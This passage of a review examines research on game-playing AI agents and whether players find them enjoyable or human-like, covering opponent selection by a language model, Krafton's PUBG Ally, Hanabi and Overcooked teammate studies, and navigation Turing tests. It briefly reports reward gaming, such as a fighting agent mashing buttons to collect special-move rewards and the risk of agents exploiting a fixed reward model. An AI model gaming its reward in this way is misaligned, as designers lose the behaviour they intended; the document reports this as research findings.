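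The researchers gave each type of opponent its own mix of hand-written reward terms. These terms could reward special moves, keeping a distance, throwing projectiles or staying in the air, and penalise jumps or ordinary attacks. The types included a defensive fighter, a coward and a "newbie" for inexperienced players. Agents spent 30% of their training against the game's built-in opponents and 70% against earlier versions of themselves. According to Wang and colleagues, training an agent only against the built-in opponents tends to make it repeat a memorised sequence of buttons, while training it only against itself led to endless crouching or jumping kicks.

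These rewards also had a loophole. An agent rewarded for special moves performed 156% more of them per round than an earlier system, while the same network without that reward performed 64% more. However, the rewarded agent's ordinary attacks also increased. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to press roughly the right buttons repeatedly until a special move came out. Players might see that as button-mashing rather than skill.

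The language model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, chooses the next opponent in three steps:

1. After a match, the player can write a comment about it.
2. The computer combines the comment with the player's record, including their win rate, current streak, last opponent and use of special moves.
3. The language model reads all this, along with written principles for matching players to opponents, and picks the next opponent's type and character.

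Six people, some with very little gaming experience, tested the system. Each played five matches against opponents chosen by the language model and five against opponents picked at random from the same collection. The language model needed time to choose, so the researchers added waits of one to two minutes before the random matches as well. Players answered questions after every match and after each set of five. They rated each set by choosing one of four answers, which the researchers scored from 0 for "not enjoyable" to 3 for "very enjoyable".

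On average, players enjoyed the language model's choices more, found the difficulty more suitable and preferred that set overall. They rated the variety of opponents about the same, which makes sense because both sets came from the same collection. Wang and colleagues had only six participants and ran no significance tests. They also do not say whether half the players started with each set.

Unlike Sony's study, this one included questions about players' enjoyment. But random choice is a weak baseline, because it can give a beginner a strong opponent in match after match. A simple rule that picked weaker fighters after a losing streak might have done just as well, but the study did not include one. It also cannot show whether the written comments helped, because the language model always had the player's record too. The effect of the training signal was not tested, because the same trained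 agents appeared in both sets.

### PUBG Ally and its reception

In June 2026, the South Korean company Krafton released PUBG Ally, a companion that takes spoken orders from one player as a teammate in the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Its character is called Ella. Krafton's developers explain how it works in an interview published by NVIDIA, which supplies some of the technology. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text for a language model with 2 billion parameters, which interprets them and can look up facts about the match, such as how many bullets Ally has left, before choosing a reply and an action. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules, carries out the action and handles aiming and movement, because waiting for the language model would be too slow in a firefight.

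Sony's agent learned each style by reinforcement learning but takes requests as numbers. Ally accepts ordinary speech but can only carry out actions that the developers connected to the language model. Many of the orders players give it are about what to do, such as finding an item, rather than how to fight.

Ally can apply a player's request to later matches. One player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match onwards it looked for one without being asked again. Ally only adds the preference to that player's stored profile, so it doesn't carry over to other players, though the player may feel they have taught Ally something.

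Players also influenced Ally's training, though less directly. Krafton compared versions of the language model in live matches, collected surveys and written comments, and used feedback from more than a thousand players to decide what to tune. The developers report that players valued quick responses but give no scores. A listing for a November talk, AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), advertises lessons from tests with real players but includes no results.

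Krafton wants Ally to be a humanlike character that people would want as a partner, rather than to play as well as possible. In *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, 곽 (2026) quotes the head of the company's game AI research as saying that players dislike bots that are too good.

TechRadar's *I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce* (2026) describes more players as baffled or scathing than curious, with complaints that Ally talked too much. Chatter can be a handicap in a game where players listen for footsteps. But the article relied on a demonstration video and a Reddit thread as the beta opened, so it mainly reflects what players expected.

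AllThings.How's guide to the beta, titled *PUBG Ally Duo*, describes more specific failures. Ally marked an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees, then insisted that no enemies were in sight when some were plainly visible. It also did not fire while an enemy shot at point-blank range. Even a perfect understanding of the player's words would not have prevented these failures of perception and combat.

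Four weeks after the beta ended, Krafton's chief executive told investors that players had responded well to Ally's entertainment value and quality, and that the company was developing an upgraded version (문, 2026, *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*). The remarks included no figures, and the company had good reason to emphasise the praise because it was considering whether it could charge for the feature.

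Some players may enjoy talking to Ally, so favourable ratings would not show that they liked it because it followed orders. In 404 Media's *I Replaced My Friends With AI Because They Won't Play Tarkov*, a journalist says he was surprised to enjoy a chatbot's company while he played a gruelling shooting game, although he eventually shut it down. Krafton could separate the two effects by letting players try two versions of Ally that talk equally well, only one of which changes how it plays when asked.

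## Which teammates players prefer and how agents are trained to suit them

People judge a teammate by the team's results and by the teammate's actions. The card game *Hanabi* helps separate the two because partners share one score and are not allowed to talk, so a player has little to judge by except the score and the partner's moves.

Players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The best possible score is 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

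### Why the score says little about the rating

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 29 people played three games with each of two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that reflect common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The participants did not know which agent was which.

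Participants clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, although team scores did not differ significantly. They also trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and thought it played better. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

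The 19 experienced players in the group disliked Other-Play most, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Players complained that it ignored their hints. Some versions of Other-Play also use colour hints as a signal to discard the fifth card, a convention that a new partner has no way of knowing. But the experiment tested only one agent of each kind, so it cannot show whether people dislike learned play in general or only this agent's play.

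The 2025 study therefore used eight agents: SmartBot, a second rule-based agent, one that moved at random, and five trained by reinforcement learning. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. To motivate participants, the researchers paid each one \$5 plus \$1 for every point of their average score. After each set of games, participants rated their agreement with statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. The answers added up to a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, which did not include enjoyment.

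The researchers also had the agents play 125 games in each possible pairing, without people, and measured how each one behaved. They then checked which measures went with higher teamwork ratings:

| Property of the agent | Correlation with rating, all eight agents | Correlation without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with human partners | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
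| Score with other types of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely each move is linked to the partner's previous one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows will fit | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Without the random agent, the correlation between the score with human partners and the ratings is 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives 0.04, which means that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for about 4% of the variance in ratings. The line is also shallow, since five extra points in the game go with one extra point in the rating. Including the random agent raises the share to 12%, because it scored terribly and people rated it lowest.

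The other 96% of the variation in ratings partly reflects chance and differences between people, some of whom rate every partner generously. None of the other properties predicts ratings well either. The strongest predictor, the link between successive moves, accounts for about 11%, though the researchers fitted it with a curve, which can follow the data more closely than a line.

The measures from games between agents also have only one value per agent, so without the random agent, those correlations rest on seven agents. A property may look important only because the better-liked agents happen to share it. Siu and colleagues found the properties too closely related to separate their effects.

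They nevertheless hope that such measures can help shape a reward for training, since an agent can be scored on them without people. But training an agent to maximise variety would make it more like the random agent, which people liked least. Although more varied play went with higher ratings among the seven ordinary agents, the random agent's actions were the most varied of all.

### Moves that look like mistakes

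Game theorists call a move dominated if it is bad whatever the partner does next. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds of dominated move that a person can spot at once: discarding a card that the agent's information shows is playable, and playing a card that this information shows will not fit.

Among the seven ordinary agents, each extra percentage point in the rate of the first mistake was associated with a teamwork rating 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. These agents made the mistake on only 0% to 0.5% of their turns, so a full percentage point is outside the observed range. The random agent made it on 4.1% of turns, and the same trend would put its rating 37 points below that of an agent that never made the mistake, which is impossible on this scale. SmartBot made the mistake about four times as often as Other-Play, yet the two received similar teamwork ratings in this study. The strong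 preference from 2021 did not reappear in this measure, perhaps because two thirds of the earlier participants were experienced players.

Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a partner's last move seemed "questionable". The researchers gave no examples, so people applied their own standards. When people pressed it after a discard, the agent had discarded a card it knew it could play 13% of the time. When they pressed it after a play, the agent had played a card it knew would not fit 43% of the time. In games between agents, every agent except the random one made each of these mistakes on about 1% of turns or less, so people evidently noticed them. Yet most presses followed moves that were neither of these mistakes. Among the seven ordinary agents, knowingly playing a card that would not fit was not reliably related to the rating.

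A strong move can also look like a mistake if it pays off only several turns later. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to the human partner beforehand. Avoiding them could lower the score, and the researchers did not test either option.

### Off-belief learning

Three of the best-liked agents came from off-belief learning, a method that discourages private codes. The first-level agent learns to act only on what the cards and hints literally reveal. If its partner points out two red cards, it concludes that they are red and does not look for a hidden message. Each higher-level agent assumes that its partner plays at the level below. The study used levels one, two and four.

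These agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, above those of the rule-based agents. They learned without recordings of human play and without marks or comparisons from people, so an agent does not need human feedback to be a well-liked partner. The ratings also show that players who disliked Other-Play in 2021 were not objecting to learned agents in general.

Skill with many kinds of AI partner does not explain the off-belief agents' ratings. The level-four agent averaged 13.5 points with other types of agent, against 16.4 for Other-Play, which people rated lower. It did score highest with copies of itself, at 24.2, and it almost never discarded a card it knew it could play. Literal play may also be easier for a stranger to follow. The study cannot show which of these mattered, because the off-belief agents differed from the rest in all three.

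None of the eight agents had learned from people's judgements, so the study also does not show whether human feedback would have produced an even better partner. The researchers had to leave out agents trained on recordings of human games because the developers had not released them.

### Rewarding an agent for what it adds

Partners in *Hanabi* share a single score, but players of *Honor of Kings* also have personal goals, such as getting multiple kills and capturing resources. Gao and colleagues retrained the Wukong agent to help its human teammates achieve these goals, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain.

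A simple approach would be to reward the agent whenever the player achieves something. The trouble is that players achieve a good deal by themselves. If a player wins a fight alone while the agent stands nearby, the agent receives a reward for standing nearby. The researchers therefore estimate what the player would have achieved anyway and subtract it:

gain = G_H − V_H(s)

G_H is the player's return from a given moment on, counted in points for the player's own goals. V_H(s) is the average return the player would get from the same situation with the original Wukong agent as a teammate. For example, if a player approaching a monster would go on to collect an average of 3 points with that agent, V_H(s) is 3.

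| What the new agent does | Player's return | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the monster and protects the player | 5 | +2 |
| Leaves the monster and goes elsewhere | 4 | +1 |
| Follows the player without helping | 3 | 0 |
| Takes the monster | 2 | −1 |

Only the first two actions count as help. The method then compares each helpful action with the average positive gain in that situation, which a second network estimates. It adds the result to the agent's ordinary advantage, A, which reflects its own chances of winning:

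push = A + α × (gain − average positive gain)

The researchers set α to 2. If the agent takes the two helpful actions equally often, the average positive gain is 1.5. Protecting the player then adds 2 × (2 − 1.5) = +1. If the agent's own advantage for that action is −0.4, the total is +0.6, so training makes the action more likely.

In the first stage of training, the original Wukong played alongside a program that had learned to imitate human players, and a network learned to predict how well that program would do. In the second stage, the network stayed fixed while Wukong was retrained. Half of the practice matches included the imitation program. The other half had only agents, because training on helpfulness alone had damaged Wukong's play.

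To test whether subtracting the baseline mattered, Gao and colleagues trained another agent on the same goals without subtracting it. It had the same network and training resources, but its comparison point was how well the player did with the current agent, so that point moved as the agent changed. In 10,000 simulated matches, this agent also helped the imitation program reach its goals, but it tended to follow its partner around for the entire match, and its win rate fell so low that the researchers did not try it with people. The agent trained on gains followed its partner more than Wukong did, but mostly when that was useful, and its win rate fell only slightly.

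The 30 players in the human test gave four ratings after each match, from 1 for "terrible" to 5 for "perfect":

| Rating | Less skilled players: Wukong | Less skilled players: gain-trained agent | Stronger players: Wukong | Stronger players: gain-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonable its behaviour was | 2.03 | 3.60 | 2.81 | 4.06 |
| How much it helped with personal goals | 2.10 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 4.14 |
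| Gaming experience | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Overall preference | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

All four ratings rose by more than a point in both groups, although the players won slightly fewer matches. The game's statistics are consistent with these ratings. With the new agent, the less skilled players averaged 0.75 multiple kills per match instead of 0.37, and their personal performance score rose from 7.4 to 9.1, just above the stronger players' 8.9 with Wukong.

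The researchers calculated the margins of error from individual matches, although each player contributed 20. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger than those margins. The gaps are so wide that accounting for this is unlikely to change the overall direction. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the extra training, the added module and the instructions (see the opening section).

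People's opinions shaped the reward only through the survey used to choose the goals, not through a model fitted to their preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on human feedback could supply the goals instead, which would help with preferences that are hard to measure. For instance, a player may want a teammate who doesn't steal the limelight, which no single number in the game measures.

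Designers can also limit when the agent helps. One version helped the player only when it estimated that the team's position was above a chosen threshold, and otherwise focused on winning. Raising the threshold brought more wins and less help. Such a threshold could suit players who enjoy personal glory in a comfortable match but prefer a serious teammate in a close one. The researchers tested the threshold only in simulation.

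### Warmth and competence

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, made a more controlled comparison, using four agents that shared a design and differed in only two settings. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether the stranger means well) and competence (whether the stranger is capable). McKee and colleagues asked whether the same judgements explain which agents people like.

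In the game *Coins*, two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player collects only their own colour, but each is always tempted to take the other's coins too.

Two of the agents learned only from their own points. The other two were trained on a reward that also depended on the other player's points, and they learned to leave that player's coins alone. The researchers made one agent in each pair clumsy by overriding half of its chosen actions. People saw the agents trained on both players' points as warmer, and the agents whose actions were not overridden as more competent.

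In the first experiment, 101 people played three rounds with each agent and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. They also stated their preference between every pair of agents. Their ratings of warmth and competence accounted for about 44% of the variation in these preferences, while their own scores in the game accounted for about 36%. A second experiment, with 99 people and a version of the game in which nobody could lose points, showed the same pattern.

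In the third experiment, each of 301 participants played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Unlike a stated preference, this choice had consequences for the participant. Perceived warmth again predicted the decision better than the score did. Each one-unit increase in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of staying with the agent by 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance to about 68%.

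In the first two experiments, people unexpectedly tended to like an agent less if they thought it more competent, and they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. Losing more coins to a skilled selfish player can't fully explain this, because perceived competence still predicted preferences after the researchers accounted for participants' scores. McKee and colleagues leave the cause open. In the third experiment, competence made no clear difference to which agent people chose.

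Players' written comments on the dot-collecting game were surprisingly emotional. Some felt guilty about taking coins from a considerate agent, and one wanted to download the program and erase the selfish agent.

The same person rated an agent's warmth and then said whether they liked it, so liking may have raised the warmth rating as well as the reverse. The preference for considerate agents does not depend on those ratings, because the researchers controlled which agents were considerate by changing a coded reward. In both this study and the *Honor of Kings* study, agents became better companions when the other player's results counted in their training, and neither study needed human ratings or comparisons to train them this way.

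### Partners in the kitchen

*Overcooked* is a cooking game that researchers have simplified for experiments. In their version, two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. Both earn the same reward for every dish, so they have no reason to compete, but they get in each other's way. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself may expect everyone to walk round the kitchen in the same direction.

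Researchers usually tackle this by training the agent with more varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also varied the kitchens. They first trained a group of agents across many computer-generated kitchens and kept early, clumsy versions as well as finished ones. A new agent then practised with all of them while learning to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

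Each of 73 people played with this agent and five others. It scored highest with people, although it had not trained in the test kitchens, and participants rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less of an obstacle. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also learned to anticipate its partner by estimating where an out-of-sight partner was and what they would do next. Both agents learned from the game's reward and simulated partners, without human feedback.

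Players sometimes prefer an agent that scores lower. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an agent called COLE that outscored its rivals in three kitchens but received slightly lower ratings than one of them, MEP. After looking at the recorded games, the researchers attributed this to MEP always moving counterclockwise around the kitchen. A partner that keeps to one route is easy to adapt to, even if the route is not always the best.

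Most of these questions concern how well the partner cooperates. In *CooT* (2025), for example, participants ranked agents by their "cooperation ability", which may not match how much they enjoyed the game.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did ask about enjoyment. Their agent takes style weights as an input, much like Sony's coachable agents, and can be set to favour or avoid tasks such as delivering dishes or putting onions in the pot. In their study, 59 people compared this agent, with its settings hidden and neutral, with one that had practised only with itself. They scored higher with the adjustable agent and preferred it in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, one cook fills the pots, plates the food and delivers it, so the varied settings gave the other cook little useful practice.

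In a second experiment, 116 people played with the same agent under three conditions. They could choose its settings, see them but not change them, or not see them at all. After each round they rated the agent as a partner on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the first two conditions than when the settings were hidden, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves.

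| Condition | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Players found the partner more predictable when they knew its settings, but not reliably more enjoyable. When they could choose the settings, they found it both more predictable and more enjoyable. Each extra dish was associated with a rise of 1.23 in enjoyment, about the same as the effect of being able to choose. This link between score and enjoyment was much stronger than in *Hanabi*, perhaps partly because the analysis accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others, which the simple correlations in *Hanabi* did not.

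People also gave up some performance for a partner with a clear job. Although they earned a bonus for every dish, in three of the five kitchens they tended to encourage their partner to do one task and discourage it from doing the other, even where another setting would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability, though some players may not have known which setting scored best.

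Participants also expected more of a partner when they controlled its settings. They liked any partner more when it seemed to follow its settings, but the difference was greater when they had chosen the settings themselves. Players who can direct a teammate in a game may therefore be more disappointed when it doesn't follow their directions.

### Learning a teammate's reward from comparisons

None of these partners learned from people's judgements of their play. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, which extended learning from pairwise preferences to teams of one person and one agent. They describe their work as the first to do so. The person compares two recordings of the team, and the computer fits a reward model to those choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues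 used for Atari.

Labellers' comparisons of clips are harder to learn from when the agent plays in a team. If a labeller prefers one clip of an agent playing alone, the agent must have done something better, but in a clip of two cooks, the human cook may have made the difference. The agent also needs a partner to practise with, and training can take millions of steps, far more than any person will play. The agent could practise with a model of the person, but then it has to learn how the person acts as well as what they like.

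Bhambri and colleagues gave the agent access to the human partner's real actions for varying portions of its training, then replaced them with random actions. In simulated walking and driving tasks, agents learned much less well when they lacked good information about the partner or when the partner switched between several ways of doing the task. They learned best when the partner kept to one plan that the agent knew in full, which is hard to expect of someone playing for fun.

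They also ran a study with 20 people in a cooking game to test whether people would rather adapt to an agent or follow a plan of their own. Everyone finished the task when they followed a fixed plan. When they could adapt to the agent, half finished without doing so. Adapting took more time per action, and people reported more frustration and mental effort when they did not have a fixed plan. This is a reason to make the agent do more of the adapting, and it could be trained to do so with comparisons. But the participants did not play with a partner trained on comparisons, so the study does not show whether they would have liked one better.

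## Which behaviour players see as human

People can like a teammate that never learned from human play, as they did in *Hanabi*, but liking an agent is different from finding it human. Researchers usually test whether an agent seems human by showing people recordings of play and asking which character a person controlled.

### A Turing test for walking

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) replaced the conversation with a short journey through a video game. The character landed on a map about 500 metres long and had to reach one of 16 places. Judges watched two videos side by side, one of a person playing and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was more likely to be human.

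The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction and distance of the goal. The other also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both earned points for getting closer to the goal, plus 1 for reaching it. They lost 1 point for falling off the map and 0.01 for every step.

Both agents reached the goal reliably, but people rarely mistook either for a human player. The 60 judges, all Microsoft employees, picked the real person over the numbers-only agent 77% of the time and over the agent with the image 84% of the time. Yet when they compared the two agents directly, most thought the one with the image was more human, so their view of an agent depended partly on what they compared it with. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the clips the judges had already seen may have influenced their answers.

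### Why score-trained agents jitter

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) found three odd habits in recordings of the same two agents. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected.

The reward explains the first two habits, as it did for the agent that dragged along walls in the opening section, because an agent loses no points for looking odd. Swinging the camera, for example, doesn't lower the score if the character arrives just as soon. An agent starts by trying movements at random, and reinforcement learning doesn't discourage the ones that lose no points. The controls probably made the jerkiness worse. The smallest turn was 30 degrees, so an agent that needed to turn by 10 had to overshoot and correct itself.

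Milani and colleagues took the agent with the image and added three penalties to its reward: one for fast camera movements, one of 0.05 for hitting a wall, and one of 0.01 for covering too little ground in a step. The agent took about five steps per second, so the penalty for hitting a wall equalled the penalty for a one-second delay. They also doubled the number of turning angles and reduced the smallest turn to 18 degrees. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the judges' opinions of them.

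A penalty discourages a behaviour only if it is larger than the reward the behaviour brings. In the zone-control contest at Electronic Arts, the score-trained bots lost 0.02 points for each jump and gained 3 points for each kill, so a jump was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a kill by about 0.7 percentage points. One player gave "random jumps" as a reason for thinking these bots were artificial.

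Inhuman precision also comes from the reward. In the BotPrize contest, judges tried to tell bots from people in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. In TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players*, the developers of one winning bot explain that a bot whose only goal is to eliminate enemies will evolve perfect aim. They therefore made their bot's aim worse during rapid movements and at long distances, then let it become as good as it could within those limits. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012), the judges found this bot more human-like than half of the human players.

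Aim is not the only thing that can give a bot away. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that bots in the same game often pick up items without looking at them, because they read the items' positions directly from the game's data. Bots can also react faster than any person. Some researchers have therefore given agents simulated delays, slips of the hand, tiredness, and "confusion" when many enemies suddenly surround them.

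### The cues that judges named

Milani and colleagues recruited judges through Mechanical Turk. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, with a person playing in one video and one of the three agents playing in the other, and explained every choice in writing.

| Agent | Judges | Median share of pairs in which judges picked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 50 | 83% |
| With image | 50 | 83% |
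| With image, added penalties and finer turns | 92 | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the typical judge could not tell the third agent from a person. The researchers count this as passing the test. But every judge in a group saw the same six pairs, so the result is based on 92 people's opinions of only six recordings of the agent. The researchers also introduced the new penalties and the finer turns together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

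The researchers sorted 395 of the written explanations by the reasons people gave. Smoothness of movement was the most common, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip human and 49% of the reasons for calling one artificial. Judges also looked for a sense of purpose, and for signs that the character noticed its surroundings, for example by keeping to a path or collecting power-ups. Others mentioned collisions, compared the character's movements with their own way of playing, or said they just had a feeling.

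Judges used the same cues but interpreted them differently. Those who got at least five of the six pairs right tended to describe human movement as smooth. Less accurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly. Picking the jerkier character as the machine works well only until developers train agents to move more smoothly.

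Asking judges which character moved "more like a human would in the real world" also caused some confusion. One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by such a long drop. Another thought a brief bump into a wall looked human, because distracted players do that. Penalising every collision may remove a mistake that some people would find convincingly human.

Experience with games did not make judges more accurate. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone knows what walking looks like, and they expect experience to matter more in a full match. *Expressive Avatars*, a study of the team game *League of Legends*, supports that view. It reports that a novice might struggle at first to tell the standard bots from people, but that this changes with a little practice.

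Players may find it harder to recognise a bot while playing with it, because they have no second character to compare it with. In the experiment in *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments*, 10 of the 22 people who played with a human thought their co-player was human. So did 5 of the 22 who played with a simple agent and 7 of the 22 who played with a more social one. Judgements were 61% accurate across the human and simple-agent groups and 57% accurate across the human and social-agent groups, neither of which is reliably better than guessing. The simple agent stayed much closer to participants than human co-players did, but the distance between players was not reliably related to whether people thought their partner was human.

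### Could a program do the judging?

People are too slow to judge every version of an agent during training, so Devlin and colleagues trained several networks to do it. The networks learned from recordings labelled as human or agent. The best ones correctly identified 85% of new recordings, using only the character's position over time.

However, the networks were bad at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human. Training needs this judgement because an agent improves in small steps, and every version along the way is still recognisably a bot. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using their networks as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed network. Ibarz and colleagues had seen this happen in Atari games when they stopped updating a reward model.

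Milani and colleagues watched the earlier agents, decided what looked wrong and wrote the penalties for their own agent in code. They suggest that players could instead compare clips of an agent, and that it could learn from their choices. This might capture details that are hard to write as penalties.

### Agents limited to human movements

Engineers have to think of every penalty in advance. They can instead let the agent choose only from movements that people have made. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. For each task, the researchers had 25 recordings of people controlling the hand and used about 90% of them for training.

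Their method, Macro Action Quantization or MAQ, works as follows:

1. The computer cuts the human recordings into overlapping sequences of actions. Sequences of nine worked best.
2. A network called an encoder turns each sequence, along with the situation in which it began, into a list of numbers.
3. The computer replaces this list with the nearest entry in a small codebook, so that similar movements share an entry.
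4. A second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the sequence from the entry and the situation.
5. In reinforcement learning, the agent picks an entry, the decoder turns it into a sequence that suits the current situation, and the hand carries it out before the agent chooses again.

The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising

loss = |m − m′|² + |fixed(e) − c|² + 0.25 · |e − fixed(c)|²

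Here m is the recorded sequence, m′ is the rebuilt one, e is the encoder's output and c is the nearest codebook entry. "Fixed" means the term does not change that quantity. The first term makes the rebuilt sequence accurate, the second moves the entry towards the movements it stands for, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

The reward still measures only success at the task. An agent that has to commit to nine steps of roughly human movement has less opportunity to twitch back and forth than one that picks an action at every step, but it cannot react to anything until the sequence is over.

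The researchers applied MAQ to three reinforcement-learning methods and asked 19 people to judge the results. In the first test, people saw a recording of a human next to one of an agent and picked the human. In the second, a ranking test, they saw two clips that could come from any of the agents or from a person, and picked the more human-like one. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests with 22 people and a new version of MAQ, called HiMAQ, in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. The table shows how often people chose each option.

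| Who or what moved the hand | 2025: chosen over a human | 2025: ranking test | 2026: chosen over a human | 2026: ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | | 74% | | 71% |
| HiMAQ, best agent | | | 43% | 54% |
| MAQ, best agent | 39% | 71% | 37% | 48% |
| MAQ added to the reward-only method | 34% | 61% | 33% | 38% |
| Imitation only | 24% | 43% | 24% | |
| Reward only | 19% | 14% | 18% | |

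In the 2025 ranking test, the agent trained purely on reward won 14% of its comparisons. Essentially the same learning method won 61% with MAQ. Copying people's movements made a large difference, even though nobody had marked or compared any clips to train the agent.

The closeness of the best MAQ agent's 71% to the human 74% overstates how convincing the agent was, because both figures include many easy wins over clumsy agents. When people saw this agent next to a person, they mistook it for the human only 39% of the time. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure would be 50%. The 2026 ranking test left out the weaker agents, and the best MAQ agent's share fell from 71% to 48%.

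HiMAQ's best agent grouped movements at two levels, choosing among 64 fine types, each belonging to one of 16 broader types that the decoder turned into actions. People mistook it for a human slightly more often than they did MAQ, though Luqman and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the difference. They chose the clips from each agent's five best attempts, scored on success and similarity to human movement, so people did not see the agents' typical behaviour.

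Moving like a person sometimes made the agent less effective. The learning method behind the best MAQ agent succeeded in 68% of attempts across the four tasks on its own, 52% with MAQ and 61% with HiMAQ. In the hammering task, adding MAQ cut its success rate from 100% to 56%. Without MAQ, though, the agent had opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of the hand, and one person complained that it "opened the door rudely". MAQ raised the success rate of the agent trained on reward alone from 19% to 28%, perhaps because the human sequences gave it useful movements to start from.

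The agent trained only by imitation did not look very human either. It succeeded in only 11% of attempts, and a hand that fumbles the task is easy to recognise as a machine. One judge also mistook a human recording for a machine's because the ball overshot its target twice, an error Luqman and colleagues blame on the remote-control equipment.

These tests used a robot hand and people who watched videos, so they are not direct evidence about game characters or enjoyment. The method could still suit games, because studios can record a lot of human play. It uses such recordings differently from the Playhouse agents, which first imitated people and then learned from human marks.

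### Style and skill in team combat

The 15 players in the Electronic Arts study judged opponents they had actually played against. The table sets their votes for the most human-like team beside how often each kind of bot won:

| Bots | Chosen as most human-like | Games won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Directed by a language model | 60% | 25.6% |
| Score-trained | 33% | 1.1% |
| Rule-based | 7% | 13.3% |

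The players' comments help explain these choices. The rule-based bots always went to heal at the same level of health, stood still inside the zone, and ran straight to it at the start of each round while people were still looking for it. Players described the language-model team as less predictable, and one said it seemed to match their own way of playing. In a separate analysis, Hösch and colleagues found that this team switched between its skills in more varied ways than the rule-based bots.

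The same action could make a bot seem human or artificial. Several players thought the language-model team's jumping looked human, while another called it erratic and a sign of AI. Going for a health pack looked mechanical in the rule-based bots but human in the language-model team. Players may have objected more to how regularly the bots did something than to the action itself.

However, the language-model team also won almost twice as often as the rule-based bots and over 20 times as often as the score-trained ones. The players had to choose the team most like competent human players, so they may have rewarded skill as well as style. One player who chose the language-model team said it played better and came closer to winning.

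Skill alone cannot explain the order, though, because the score-trained bots came second. They kept their distance, used cover and concentrated their fire, which some players saw as good tactics. Even the language-model team averaged 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, just below neutral. A fairer test would adjust the bots until each kind won equally often.

### Are human-like agents more fun?

Hand-written penalties, limits on aim and recorded human movements can all make an agent seem more human, even if it isn't trained on human ratings or comparisons. It is less certain that players then enjoy the game more.

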